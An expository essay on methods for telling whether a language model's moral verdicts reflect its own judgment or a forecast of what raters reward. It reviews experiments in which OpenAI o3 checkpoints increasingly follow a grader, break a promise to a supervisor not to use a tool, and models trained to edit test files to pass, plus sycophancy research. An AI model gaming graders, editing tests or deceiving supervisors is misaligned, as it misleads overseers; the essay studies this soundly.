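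Their solution was to set two parties against each other and train two copies of the same model. One copy reads that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy reads the reverse. Each trains on about 9,000 documents, with equal amounts of text about the two parties. Both copies then solve the same programming tasks, and the researchers calculate

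gap = (share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users don't) − (share when users prefer them and the grader doesn't)

The gap is positive for a model that follows the grader, negative for one that follows users, and zero for one that follows neither.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps always favoured the party the model was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

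They then tested four checkpoints (saved stages) from an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on. Gaps between the other parties changed little, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

One experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

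| What the documents described | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Difference in percentage points | 16 | 78 |

For coding style, the paper measures gaps in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), because a rate already near 0 or 100 percent has little room to move. On that scale, the difference in promise-breaking grows from about 0.7 early to 4.2 late, so different starting points don't explain the increase.

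The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before reading any documents, so the 87 percent doesn't mean that the documents made it dishonest. Its rate fell when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate, and Højmark and colleagues suspect this is because both kept mentioning honesty. The difference between the copies' rates is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

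The method also detected models that cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models that learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. In the one based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. In the one based on Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2.

None of these experiments measured moral verdicts. One set of tasks combined programming with a moral dilemma, but the researchers scored only the style of the code. Keeping a promise is moral conduct, but a model could break one and still hold that doing so is wrong. The o3 results also come from a single training run.

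### The moral version

Nobody appears to have published the same experiment with moral verdicts, but it would be easy to set up. It could use a kind of act that divides people, such as disciplining an employee without the warning that the rules require. One copy of a model would read documents in which raters usually condemn such acts, and another would read documents in which raters usually accept them. The documents should leave out the raters' reasons, because a good reason could change the verdict of a model that judges for itself. Each copy would then rate new cases, including the supervisor's write-up, from 0 to 100, giving its verdict V and its forecast F in separate conversations.

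With invented numbers, the possible results look like this:

| | V if raters condemn | V if raters accept | F if raters condemn | F if raters accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that ignores raters | 70 | 70 | 85 | 25 |
| Predictor of raters | 85 | 25 | 85 | 25 |
| Judge that treats raters' verdicts as evidence | 74 | 62 | 85 | 25 |
| Model that the documents didn't convince | 70 | 70 | 60 | 60 |

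The difference between the two verdicts divided by the difference between the two forecasts is a useful summary. This ratio is 0 for the judge that ignores raters, 1 for the predictor, and 12/60 = 0.2 for the judge that treats raters' verdicts as evidence. For the unconvinced model, the forecasts don't differ, so the ratio is undefined. Its verdicts match those of the judge that ignores raters, so an experimenter who asked only for verdicts could not distinguish them.

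However, the forecasts can't rule out every failure. Højmark and colleagues found that models could state an implanted belief when asked about it and still not use it in a task. A copy might correctly forecast that raters condemn the write-up, yet not use that belief when asked whether the write-up was wrong. Its verdict would then seem independent of the raters, even if the copy usually answers moral questions by predicting what raters would say.

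A ratio near 0 may also mean that the model absorbed its raters' verdicts as habits during training and now repeats them without using any belief about raters. Changing that belief would then not change its verdicts, even though they all came from raters. A ratio near 1 is therefore better evidence of prediction than a ratio near 0 is of independent judgment.

How deeply training can implant beliefs is also uncertain. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a Llama model on about 56,000 documents that described exploiting flaws in a grader as compatible with good behaviour. The training did not prevent the broader misbehaviour that can follow when a model learns to exploit these flaws. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that it is hard to distinguish a model whose beliefs have changed from one that is playing a role.

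The closest published experiment changed models' assumptions about their users. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on matched sets of documents about why people use chatbots. In one set, most users wanted to help others, and in another, most wanted to exploit them. Each copy then played a game in which it had $10 and could send some of it to another player. The amount sent tripled, and the other player could return part of it.

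In one version, the other player was a chatbot user with a record of ten generous exchanges. Both copies forecast almost the same return, about $15, if they sent the full $10. But the copy that had read about helpful users sent about $8.60 on average, while the one that had read about exploitative users sent $3.70.

A moral experiment could produce the same pattern, with both copies making the same forecasts but giving different verdicts. Predicting raters could not explain the difference, because both copies would predict the same thing. But the documents might have changed the model's character, not just its belief about one kind of act. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, the copy trained on exploitative users also scored higher on tests of "dark" personality traits. An experimenter could check for this by asking both copies about acts that the documents never mention, such as lying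 to a friend. If those verdicts differed too, the documents had changed more than that one belief.

### When other people's verdicts are evidence

A sensible judge may also have good reason to shift her verdict slightly toward the majority's. If she learns that most people condemn an act she thought harmless, she may suspect that she has overlooked something. How far she should shift depends on how reliable she thinks their verdicts are about what is right.

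Suppose a model thinks it 60 percent likely that skipping the warning is wrong. It also thinks that most raters would condemn the act with a probability of 70 percent if it is wrong and 50 percent if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, learning that most raters condemn it should raise the 60 percent to

(0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 68 percent

and learning that most accept it should lower it to 47 percent. Two copies with opposite beliefs about raters could therefore reasonably differ by about 20 points. If the model trusted raters less, and replaced the 70 percent with 55, the difference should be only about 5 points.

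These are probabilities that the act is wrong, so the experimenter would have to ask for them separately from V, which measures how wrong it is. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) use this approach in *BASIL* to study sycophancy. They ask a model for its starting probability and for how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false, then compare its new probability with the one Bayes' rule gives. The comparison needs no answer key, and moral judgments are one of their three tasks. But the comparison tests only whether the model's probabilities are consistent with each other, so a model that trusts its raters far too much could pass.

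Atwell and colleagues also compare a model's answer when the user holds an opinion with its answer when an unnamed third party holds the same one. They count any extra movement towards the user as sycophancy, and they found it in several models. The moral experiment could use a similar control by telling two more copies about the verdicts of people who seem as well informed as the raters but never score models. If the raters' verdicts moved V by 12 points and the other group's moved it by 10, the model would mostly be treating both as evidence. If the raters' verdicts instead moved it by 50 points, their role as judges would be the more likely reason.

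On questions of fact, models seem to treat other people's claims as evidence. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four recent models exam questions along with a claim that supported a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the claim came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. They also deferred to the user about equally whether they expected the user or only a private grader to see the answer. Much of this deference therefore seems not to be an attempt to please the reader. However, the private grader scored answers for correctness, whereas a moral rater might reward agreement.

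Resisting other people's views is not always a sign of good judgment either. In the same study, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78 percent of the time. But in tests that included correct suggestions, Opus 5 accepted those from a more credible source only 27 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for Sonnet 5. A model whose moral verdicts never change may simply reject suggestions whether or not they are correct.

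### Drawing out answers without human labels

Researchers have also looked for methods that need no human labels, because training on such labels could produce a reporter that simulates a person's beliefs instead of reporting the information the system holds, as in Christiano and colleagues' example of the guarded diamond.

An early attempt, by Burns and colleagues in 2022, relied on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method searches a model's internal activity for a pattern that gives the two confident and opposite values. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness that Farquhar and colleagues found in 2023. If the prompt describes a character with opinions, the method may find whether the character agrees with a statement instead of whether the statement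 is true. The character's opinions also fit the pattern, because someone who accepts a statement will normally reject its negation, and a forecast of what raters believe would fit it for the same reason.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a method called internal coherence maximization. It starts with a few examples, typically eight, that have random labels such as "true" or "false". It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the others, and repairs any contradictions. The score for a whole set of labels is

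U = αP − I

where P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, I counts the contradictions, and α sets the balance between them. The method keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, which helps it escape from a poor set of labels. Finally, the model trains on the labels it has produced.

This method worked as well as training on correct answers when the questions were about grade-school mathematics and common misconceptions. On a test of which chatbot reply was more helpful and harmless, it did better than training on labels from individual people. But the answer key for that test was the majority vote of four people, so the model could have done well just by predicting the vote.

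Better evidence of independence comes from a task people find hard, telling which of two blog posts a man wrote. The method was right about 80 percent of the time and people about 60 percent, so the model wasn't just reproducing human guesses. The answers could be checked only because the bloggers had stated their gender, and moral questions have no similar record of correct answers.

Wen and colleagues also built a task on which their method had to fail. They labeled whichever of two poems mentioned the sun as the better one, and didn't give the model this rule. The method did no better than guessing, because it can only find a distinction that is already salient to the model.

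In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that much simpler methods achieved most of the same improvement. Showing the model a few examples with random labels closed 53 to 93 percent of the gap between its unaided accuracy and its accuracy with many correctly labelled examples. They also had trouble reproducing the original results. On the chatbot replies, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75 percent, then fell to 46 percent. On common misconceptions, the check for contradictions had used the answer key, which could have inflated the scores.

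Their main warning is that such methods may fail where people hold a mistaken belief that is consistent and stands out to the model. Suppose nearly everyone in the model's training text thinks a certain practice is acceptable. Labelling every instance "acceptable" would be coherent and easy to predict, so the method would probably choose those labels even if the model had the information to see that the practice was wrong. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reaches the related theoretical conclusion that these methods succeed when the model's starting assumptions are close to whatever process produced the correct answers.

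Canavan and colleagues tested several methods on harder material. They changed mathematics problems to include a character who agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points, while adding punctuation to a solution usually changed it by less than 5. When the researchers asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, almost every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

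The researchers also mixed mathematics with political claims about what ought to be done, hoping that the methods would assign less confidence to the political claims. The methods assigned about equal confidence to both. On moral questions, the methods could therefore return firm verdicts that reflect a political outlook or the opinion of a character in the story.

### Inside the model

If a model keeps its own belief separate from the beliefs it attributes to others, researchers may be able to detect this in its internal activity. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activity of a 7-billion-parameter model to identify what different characters believed. But a probe can find information that the model never uses, so stronger evidence requires changing the activity and checking whether the model's answer changes.

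Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, did this with short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found two mechanisms, one of which stores the colour and which they call a value slot. When they copied the slot's activity from a text with a different colour, the model's answer changed to that colour. The slot doesn't separate belief from reality, because changes that controlled answers about Anna's belief controlled answers about the real cup almost as well.

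The separation comes from a second mechanism, the router, which acts when the model reaches the end of the question. To test it, the researchers copied the model's activity on a text about somebody's belief into its processing of a question about the real colour. The model switched to the colour Anna believed the cup to be, and never gave the colour from the other text. Belief and reality had largely separate routers. When the researchers removed the belief router from the open model OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy on questions about Anna's belief fell from 96 percent to zero. Removing the reality router had almost the same effect on questions about the real cup.

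This shows that a model can hold two answers to a question and choose between them. But the text stated the true colour, so the model only had to look it up. A dilemma can state what raters think of the write-up, but the model has to work out for itself whether the act was wrong. The models were also small (7 to 14 billion parameters).

Researchers could still try the same technique on moral questions by looking for the router behind "Do raters call this wrong?" and removing it. If the model could then no longer answer "Is this wrong?" either, but still answered other questions normally, its verdict would seem to depend on its forecast. If the model still gave the same verdict, it would not be using a forecast to reach it, though it could still have learned the verdict from raters.

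A different kind of internal measurement could show whether documents about raters had changed the model's moral beliefs or only what it says. Kumar and colleagues used statements about cities and translations to find a pattern of activity that distinguishes true statements from false ones. In each trained copy of the model, the claims from its own documents scored as truer than the rival claims. In the moral experiment, researchers could score both "Raters condemn skipping the warning" and "Skipping the warning is wrong". If the model's verdict had changed but only the first statement looked truer, the model would seem to be giving the raters' answer without believing it. Researchers would first have to show that the pattern works for moral claims, since Canavan and colleagues found that similar measures can track political leaning instead of truth.

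*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) created clearer cases by first recording a model's answers to science and mathematics questions, then adding a user who preferred a different answer, and selecting the replies in which the model switched to that answer. The first answer serves as the model's own belief because no user had yet expressed a view. An experimenter can also leave the user's opinion out of a prompt that asks for a moral verdict, but can't remove what the model learned from its raters during training.

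## Explanations of a gap and how to test between them

Suppose a model rates the supervisor's write-up 75 for wrongness and forecasts that raters will give it an average of 45. The gap of 30 could come from random inconsistency or a bad forecast. The model's own rating could also be the answer it predicts raters want from an AI, the result of a fixed rule, or a response to something the raters miss. An experimenter can often tell these explanations apart by rewording the question, surveying the raters or changing the case.

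### Noise

A model's moral verdicts can change with details that have no moral importance. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 dilemmas from a forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a conflict. The models had to decide who was to blame. In three identical runs, they gave more than one verdict on about 8 percent of the dilemmas. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5 percent of verdicts, no more than repetition alone would explain. But retelling the conflict from another point of view, without the forum's jargon, altered 24 percent. Asking for an explanation before the verdict altered 23 percent, and so did moving the instructions to a different part of the prompt.

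Giving the models the dilemma with no instructions had the largest effect. It changed more than half of the verdicts and cut the share that blamed only the narrator from 38 to 9 percent. Models built to reason at length were not much steadier, since about 19 percent of their verdicts changed across similar tests.

The choice of verb can matter even more. For *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) asked four OpenAI models about the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever kills one person and saves five. GPT-4o answered yes to "Should I pull the lever?" in 14 percent of runs and to "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" in 99 percent. Most of its other replies to the first question were refusals or evasions, so the low figure doesn't mean it objected to pulling the lever. Nine days earlier, the same version had answered yes to the first question in 30 percent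 of runs. An experimenter who collected verdicts one week and forecasts the next could therefore find a gap caused by a change in the service.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that human moral judgments also shift with wording and order. The raters' survey therefore needs the same balanced wordings as the questions to the model.

Some of these effects are stable biases, so repeating the question doesn't remove them. For *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) ran 1.35 million trials with ten models and 20 moral dilemmas. The models answered opposite questions, such as whether they approved or opposed a course of action. For each pair of questions, Huang calculates

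z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and b = p₊ − p₋

where p₊ is the probability that the model endorses the action when "yes" is the endorsing answer, and p₋ is the probability when "no" is. The model's stance is z, and b is its pull towards "yes". Suppose a model says yes to "Do you approve of the write-up?" 30 percent of the time and no to "Do you oppose the write-up?" 90 percent of the time. Then z is 0.2 and b is −0.6, so the model slightly approves of the write-up but has a strong pull towards the word "no". Someone who asked only the first question would conclude that it disapproves.

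In Huang's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a bias (b) of −0.91 when "yes" came first in the list of answers. The word itself accounted for −0.70 of this and the order of the answers for −0.21. GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased on the same measure, but when the answers had neutral labels such as A and B, it had a bias of 0.42 towards whichever answer affirmed the question. A bias like this can create a stable gap because it affects a yes/no verdict but not a forecast given as a percentage.

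Ratings on a scale were much steadier. Huang also had models state a decision in their own words, then used another model to classify the answers. The classified stances agreed closely with the ratings (median correlation 0.87). This seems to conflict with van Nuenen and Sachdeva's finding that free answers change verdicts, but Huang's models had to make a decision and almost always did. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave their models no instructions, the models gave no clear verdict 21 percent of the time.

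If noise explains the gap of 30, the gap should shrink or change sign across balanced wordings. A gap that stays near 30 in all of them is evidence against noise as the explanation.

### The reliability of a gap

Two steady measurements can still have an unsteady difference. Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences between cases and not random error. If the verdicts and the forecasts vary equally from case to case,

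reliability of the gap = (mean reliability − correlation) / (1 − correlation)

where the correlation is between verdicts and forecasts. If each has a reliability of 0.9 and they correlate at 0.8, the gap's reliability is

(0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5

so half of the variation in the gap is noise. As *The reliability paradox* explains, subtracting one score from another removes much of the real variation that they share, which leaves a larger proportion of error. Verdicts and forecasts will usually correlate strongly, because both are high for murder and low for jaywalking. *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* notes that the difference can be reliable when the correlation is genuinely lower. With a correlation of 0.5, the gap in this example would have a reliability of 0.8.

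Low reliability is especially misleading if researchers search hundreds of dilemmas for the largest gaps. If the average gap is zero and the reliability is 0.5, a dilemma that shows a gap of 30 should show only about 15 when they measure it again. They should therefore choose the interesting cases with one set of wordings and measure the gap with another. Averaging also helps. With four wordings whose errors are independent, the reliability rises from 0.5 to

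(4 × 0.5) / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.8

The formula for a gap assumes that errors in the verdict and the forecast are unrelated. *The reliability of difference scores when errors are correlated* examines this assumption. If a model gives both answers in one conversation, misreading the case can affect both, which is another reason to ask for them separately.

A gap can be real even if its reliability is low. Suppose a model rates every act exactly 20 points more harshly than it forecasts humans will. The gap doesn't vary between cases, so its reliability is zero or undefined, even if the measurements are perfect. *Beyond classical metrics* describes the same problem in psychophysiology. Researchers should therefore report the average gap and its margin of error alongside the reliability.

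### Misprediction

A consistently wrong forecast by the model can produce a gap that survives every rewording. If new raters give the write-up an average of 73, nearly the whole gap is forecast error. An average close to 45 would count against this explanation.

A model can forecast the public's verdict accurately and still show a gap if its own verdict is only a prediction of what a different group would say. Suppose the general public gives the write-up 45, but the people who rated the model's answers during training would give it 75. A model that only predicts its training raters would give 75 as its own verdict and 45 as its forecast of the public, a gap of 30. Researchers could detect this by asking the model for forecasts of several groups, such as forum users, managers and professional annotators. If the verdict follows the forecast for professional annotators from case to case, the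 gap may be only a difference between two groups of people. Developers rarely say exactly who rated their models, so an outside researcher may have to survey people with similar jobs and instructions.

A model's own moral view can also influence its forecasts. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) found that moral value affected models' ratings of things that had nothing to do with morality. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, gave "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" −3.8 and a sentence about paying for clean water projects 9.3, although both are grammatical. Larger commercial models didn't make this mistake about grammar, but several made a similar one about prices. For example, GPT-5.4 nano tended to rate objects as less valuable when they appeared in a description of a wrong act.

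When Cho and colleagues reversed the moral signal inside open models, the grammar and price ratings became more accurate, so the signal had been interfering with them. If moral value can lower a model's estimate of a watch's price, it could easily raise a forecast of how many people will condemn an act, which would make the gap between the model's own verdict and its forecast too small. Researchers could check whether forecasts are too high mainly where the model's verdict is harsher than the raters'. They would need to measure the forecast error against half of the raters and compare verdicts with the other half, because a chance error in a single average would affect both comparisons and create a false correlation.

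### What raters want an AI to say

The hardest explanation to rule out is that the model's "own verdict" is also a forecast, of which answer human raters would reward. During training, raters usually judge the chatbot's answer rather than the act in the dilemma, and the answers they reward may differ from the ones they would give themselves. A model that only learned to predict raters would therefore give the answer they want from an AI when asked for its own verdict, and forecast their verdicts when asked what they think of the act. The two answers can differ by the same amount in every wording, and the forecast can be perfectly accurate, even if the model has never judged the act.

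Because such a model uses a different expectation for each answer, even predicted disagreement is no longer evidence that it does more than predict.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, provide the clearest evidence that approval of an AI's answer can differ from agreement. They asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on controversial issues such as abortion and gun control, and had them rate AI answers to questions about these issues. Some answers argued for one side. Balanced ones gave a paragraph to each side and acknowledged reasonable disagreement. Average approval, on a scale from 0 to 1, was:

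| | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative answer | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Liberal answer | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced answer | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Suppose a share q of a model's raters are on the conservative side. The conservative answer earns more approval than the balanced one only if

0.74q + 0.48(1 − q) > 0.68q + 0.69(1 − q)

which requires q to be above 0.78. The threshold for the liberal answer is the same. So even if three-quarters of the raters condemned a practice, a model that maximised average approval would give the balanced answer. Asked for a rating, it might say 50 while forecasting an average of 70 from the raters. This gap of −20 could be very stable, and an observer might mistake it for independence of mind.

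The result varies between issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 percent lower for the balanced answer than for the one that took their side, and one participant complained that there were "not two sides" to the question of school vouchers. On average, people preferred answers that took their own side to balanced ones, so the study doesn't show that raters want an AI to contradict them.

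Yet a model can learn to contradict the majority even if every rater prefers an AI that agrees with him. Suppose that 60 percent of raters think an act acceptable, but not very firmly. They give an AI 0.7 for saying "acceptable" and 0.6 for saying "wrong". The other 40 percent feel strongly that it is wrong, and give 0.2 and 0.8. The average approval is

- for "acceptable", 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50
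- for "wrong", 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68

A model that maximises approval will say "wrong" and correctly forecast that only 40 percent of raters agree. This predicted disagreement comes entirely from prediction.

This can happen even when raters choose the better of two answers, as developers often have them do. People with a mild preference may choose inconsistently. If the 60 percent pick "acceptable" only 55 percent of the time and the other 40 percent pick "wrong" 95 percent of the time, "wrong" wins 65 percent of the comparisons.

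Raters may also reward an answer for flattering the person who asks. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated answers that affirmed the user 9 percent higher in quality and were 13 percent more inclined to use the model again. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites evidence that such answers can be favoured in preference data even when they are no more truthful. So if the supervisor describes the write-up herself, a model might excuse her while correctly forecasting that most people would not. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), however, found little evidence that users' choices push developers towards models with more distorting flattery. An experimenter can reduce the problem by describing the case in the third person, although this can itself change the verdict.

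Some people don't want an AI to take sides. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18 percent of respondents objected to AI that influences users' opinions. People may also want an AI to be stricter about rules. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) found that participants accepted AI more readily for checking compliance with moral rules than for making moral decisions. Raters who think the supervisor may discipline her sister as she likes might still approve of an AI that points to the shop's rule about warnings.

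Ratings of advice about selfishness show how hard it is to tell whether people want an AI with higher moral standards than their own or one that agrees with them. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used dilemmas such as whether to keep a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 when somebody else would pay $300. Participants rated the quality of altruistic advice at 79 out of 100 and of selfish advice at 39. In a later experiment, participants' own answers before any advice averaged 25 on a scale from −50 (selfish) to 50 (altruistic), so they may have preferred altruistic advice because they agreed with it, not because they wanted an AI with higher standards.

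Researchers also can't safely assume which way people's standards for an AI differ from their standards for a human. According to the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, people expect AI advisers to be more utilitarian than humans, meaning more willing to harm one person to benefit a larger number, and trust them less for it. But *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* describes experiments in which participants thought it more permissible for a robot than for a human to sacrifice one person to save four, and another experiment that found no difference. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* cites research in which people judged humans more harshly than AI for the same harm, while *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* suggests that people condemn AI drivers more strongly than human ones.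 Most of these studies concern what machines do, not what chatbots say, so they are only indirect evidence. Researchers would have to measure how people's standards differ on the dilemmas they use.

A further question to the model helps to some extent. Let A be its forecast of the rating that raters would most like an AI to give. Then

V − F = (V − A) + (A − F)

If V is 75, F is 45 and A is 74, the model gives almost exactly the answer it predicts raters want, and only one point of the 30-point gap remains unexplained. If A is 50, 25 points remain unexplained.

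However, A and V can be close even if the verdict is the model's own judgment. Truthfulness was the most common request in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, made by 49 percent of respondents. A model that judged the act for itself might therefore expect raters to want its honest judgment, and A would equal V. A and V can also be far apart even if the verdict is exactly what raters want. Training may have taught the model which answers earn approval without teaching it to describe them, so its stated forecast could be wrong.

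The better check is to show new raters AI answers with different verdicts and measure which they prefer. If the model's verdict often differs from the one they prefer, and these raters resemble those who trained it, that counts against this explanation. If the verdicts match, the contrastive belief test could still help, but the two copies of the model would have to read opposite claims about what raters want an AI to say, not just about what raters think of the act.

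### A trained policy

A developer may write rules and train its model to follow them, whatever raters think. If one rule is that nobody should face discipline without a warning, the model will condemn the supervisor's write-up even if it forecasts that most people won't. The gap then shows that the developer disagrees with the raters. Even if the developer is right, the insight came from the rule, and the model need not have noticed anything about the case that raters missed.

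A fixed ethical theory would have a similar effect. Himmelreich found that all four OpenAI models endorsed pulling the lever in almost every run when the prompt described the trolley problem in full. He worries about a "utilitarian default" that doesn't respond to the features of a case. But the models didn't apply utilitarianism to everything. With a full description, GPT-4o endorsed pulling the lever in 100 percent of runs and pushing a man to his death to save the five in the footbridge version in 0 percent, which a rule that only counts deaths can't explain.

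*Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that some of a model's moral leanings are already present before alignment training, the stage at which developers shape its behaviour, so these leanings need not come from a developer's rules. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* found that models from the same developer tend to have similar moral profiles, which suggests that training choices matter. It also found that each developer's larger and more capable models were further from the average American's ratings. Better judgment or more thorough training in the developer's values could explain that trend, but the study could not identify the cause. It suggests that models may rate disloyalty leniently because loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly.

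To test for a policy, researchers can change a morally important detail that the suspected rule leaves out. If the cashier had deliberately stolen money, many people would think a warning unnecessary. A model that condemns the write-up just as strongly is probably applying the rule about warnings. Researchers can also change how the case is told without changing the moral conflict, as *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) does to examine whether models apply a given ethical stance coherently. If the verdicts change with the relevant details but not with the telling, that counts against a crude policy. It doesn't rule out a sophisticated one, because a long enough list of rules and exceptions can imitate judgment in any finite set of cases.

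### Insight

The model may have detected something that raters missed. Many readers of the cashier's story might overlook the shop's rule that a warning comes first. The model might also detect an inconsistency in raters' judgments. Raters might excuse the supervisor for skipping the warning with her sister but condemn a manager who does the same to a stranger, even though they say family ties should make no difference at work.

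If the overlooked rule explains the gap, the model's verdict should become more lenient when the experimenter deletes the rule from the story. The raters' verdict should hardly change, because they hadn't noticed the rule. Highlighting the rule should make the raters harsher and leave the model's verdict roughly unchanged. If neither change has these effects, the rule isn't the explanation. To test whether the gap comes from an inconsistency in the raters' judgments, researchers could show them both cases together and see whether they revise the judgment that the model rejects.

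A stable misconception in the model may also explain the gap. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compared the grounds that people and models gave for their moral judgments. In one set of cases, human annotators most often selected "irrelevant" (38 percent), while models most often selected "morally wrong" (about 56 percent). Both commercial and open models did this. The paper's explanation is that models tend to respond to how morally charged a scenario is overall and can miss how its parts relate to each other. This would produce a gap across many wordings, and perhaps an accurate forecast of human verdicts, without any moral insight. Testing for it therefore requires checking the model's stated reasons against the facts of the case.

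### An illustrative study

Nobody appears to have run the following illustrative design. It would use 120 newly written dilemmas, so that models could not have seen people's verdicts on them. Each dilemma would have a second version without one morally important fact. Pilot readers would help choose these facts so that people often overlook the fact in half of the dilemmas and rarely overlook it in the other half.

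Models from four developers would answer four questions about each case, always on a scale from 0 to 100:

- How wrong was the act? (V)
- What average rating would the named group of raters give? (F)
- What rating would those raters most like an AI to give? (A)
- What average would they give after learning the facts and discussing the case? (R)

Every question would have its own conversation. Eight wordings would combine "how wrong" with "how acceptable", a rising scale with a falling one, and a first-person narrator with a third-person one. The researchers would reverse the "acceptable" ratings before averaging. With the twins, this makes

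240 cases × 4 models × 4 questions × 8 wordings = 30,720 conversations

in random order over the same few days. One half of the wordings would select the dilemmas with large gaps and the other half would measure those gaps.

New human votes would then test the forecasts. If ratings of a case have a standard deviation of 30 points, the average of 100 raters has a standard error of 3, which is precise enough to detect most forecast errors above 6 points. To test A, one group would rate AI answers that give different verdicts. To test R, a separate group would learn the facts, discuss the case in small groups, and then give their own verdicts. A close match between V and R would mean little by itself, because the model could produce R by using its own verdict as the forecast of what people would conclude on reflection.

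The last stage would test the model's reasons. New raters would judge a case, read a short passage about it, and judge it again. Some would read the model's reasons for its verdict and others equally persuasive reasons against it. To match the passages, one model would write both at the same length, and people outside the main test would rate how convincing they sound. A third group would read only the model's recommendation. This group is necessary because, in an experiment by Landes and colleagues, selfish advice with good reasons moved people no further than the same recommendation followed by a neutral summary of the dilemma, and absurd reasons moved them about 7 points the other way.

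Matching by ratings will be imperfect, so the study would also use dilemmas on which V and F are about equal and raters start from similar verdicts. Suppose that where there is a gap, reasons for the model's verdict move raters 14 points towards it and reasons against move them 6 points away. In the comparison dilemmas, the shifts are 9 and 8. The advantage of the model's side is then

(14 − 6) − (9 − 8) = 7 points

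beyond what the writing alone would explain.

The explanations predict different results:

| | Balanced wordings | Fresh votes | Answer raters prefer from an AI | Leaving out the important fact | Reasons for and against the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gap shrinks or changes sign | Forecast may be right | No steady match with V | No steady effect | No steady advantage |
| Misprediction | Gap remains | Forecast is wrong, or right only for another group | No particular match | No particular effect | No particular advantage |
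| Forecast of what raters want from an AI | Gap remains | Forecast is right | Matches V | V changes if the preferred answer does | No particular advantage |
| Trained policy | Gap remains | Forecast is right | Matches V only where the policy is popular | V changes only if the policy covers the fact | Advantage only if raters accept the policy's grounds |
| Insight | Gap remains | Forecast is right | Need not match V | V moves towards F | Reasons for V have the advantage |

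Several explanations can be true at once. A model might misjudge the raters by 10 points, add 10 because raters like a strict AI, and add another 10 because it noticed the rule about warnings. Researchers should therefore estimate how much of the gap each explanation accounts for. They should also publish their wordings and criteria in advance, because with so many possible comparisons, some will favour insight by chance.

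### Why persuading raters is still not proof

Even if the model's reasons had a clear advantage, they might be better at persuading people than at identifying what is right. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers instructed a chatbot to make people judge an immoral act more harshly if they were initially lenient, and more leniently if they were initially harsh. The direction depended only on each person's initial judgment, so a change of mind was not evidence that the new judgment was better. Models learn from people's ratings which arguments people like, and may be especially good at finding such arguments for verdicts the models already favour.

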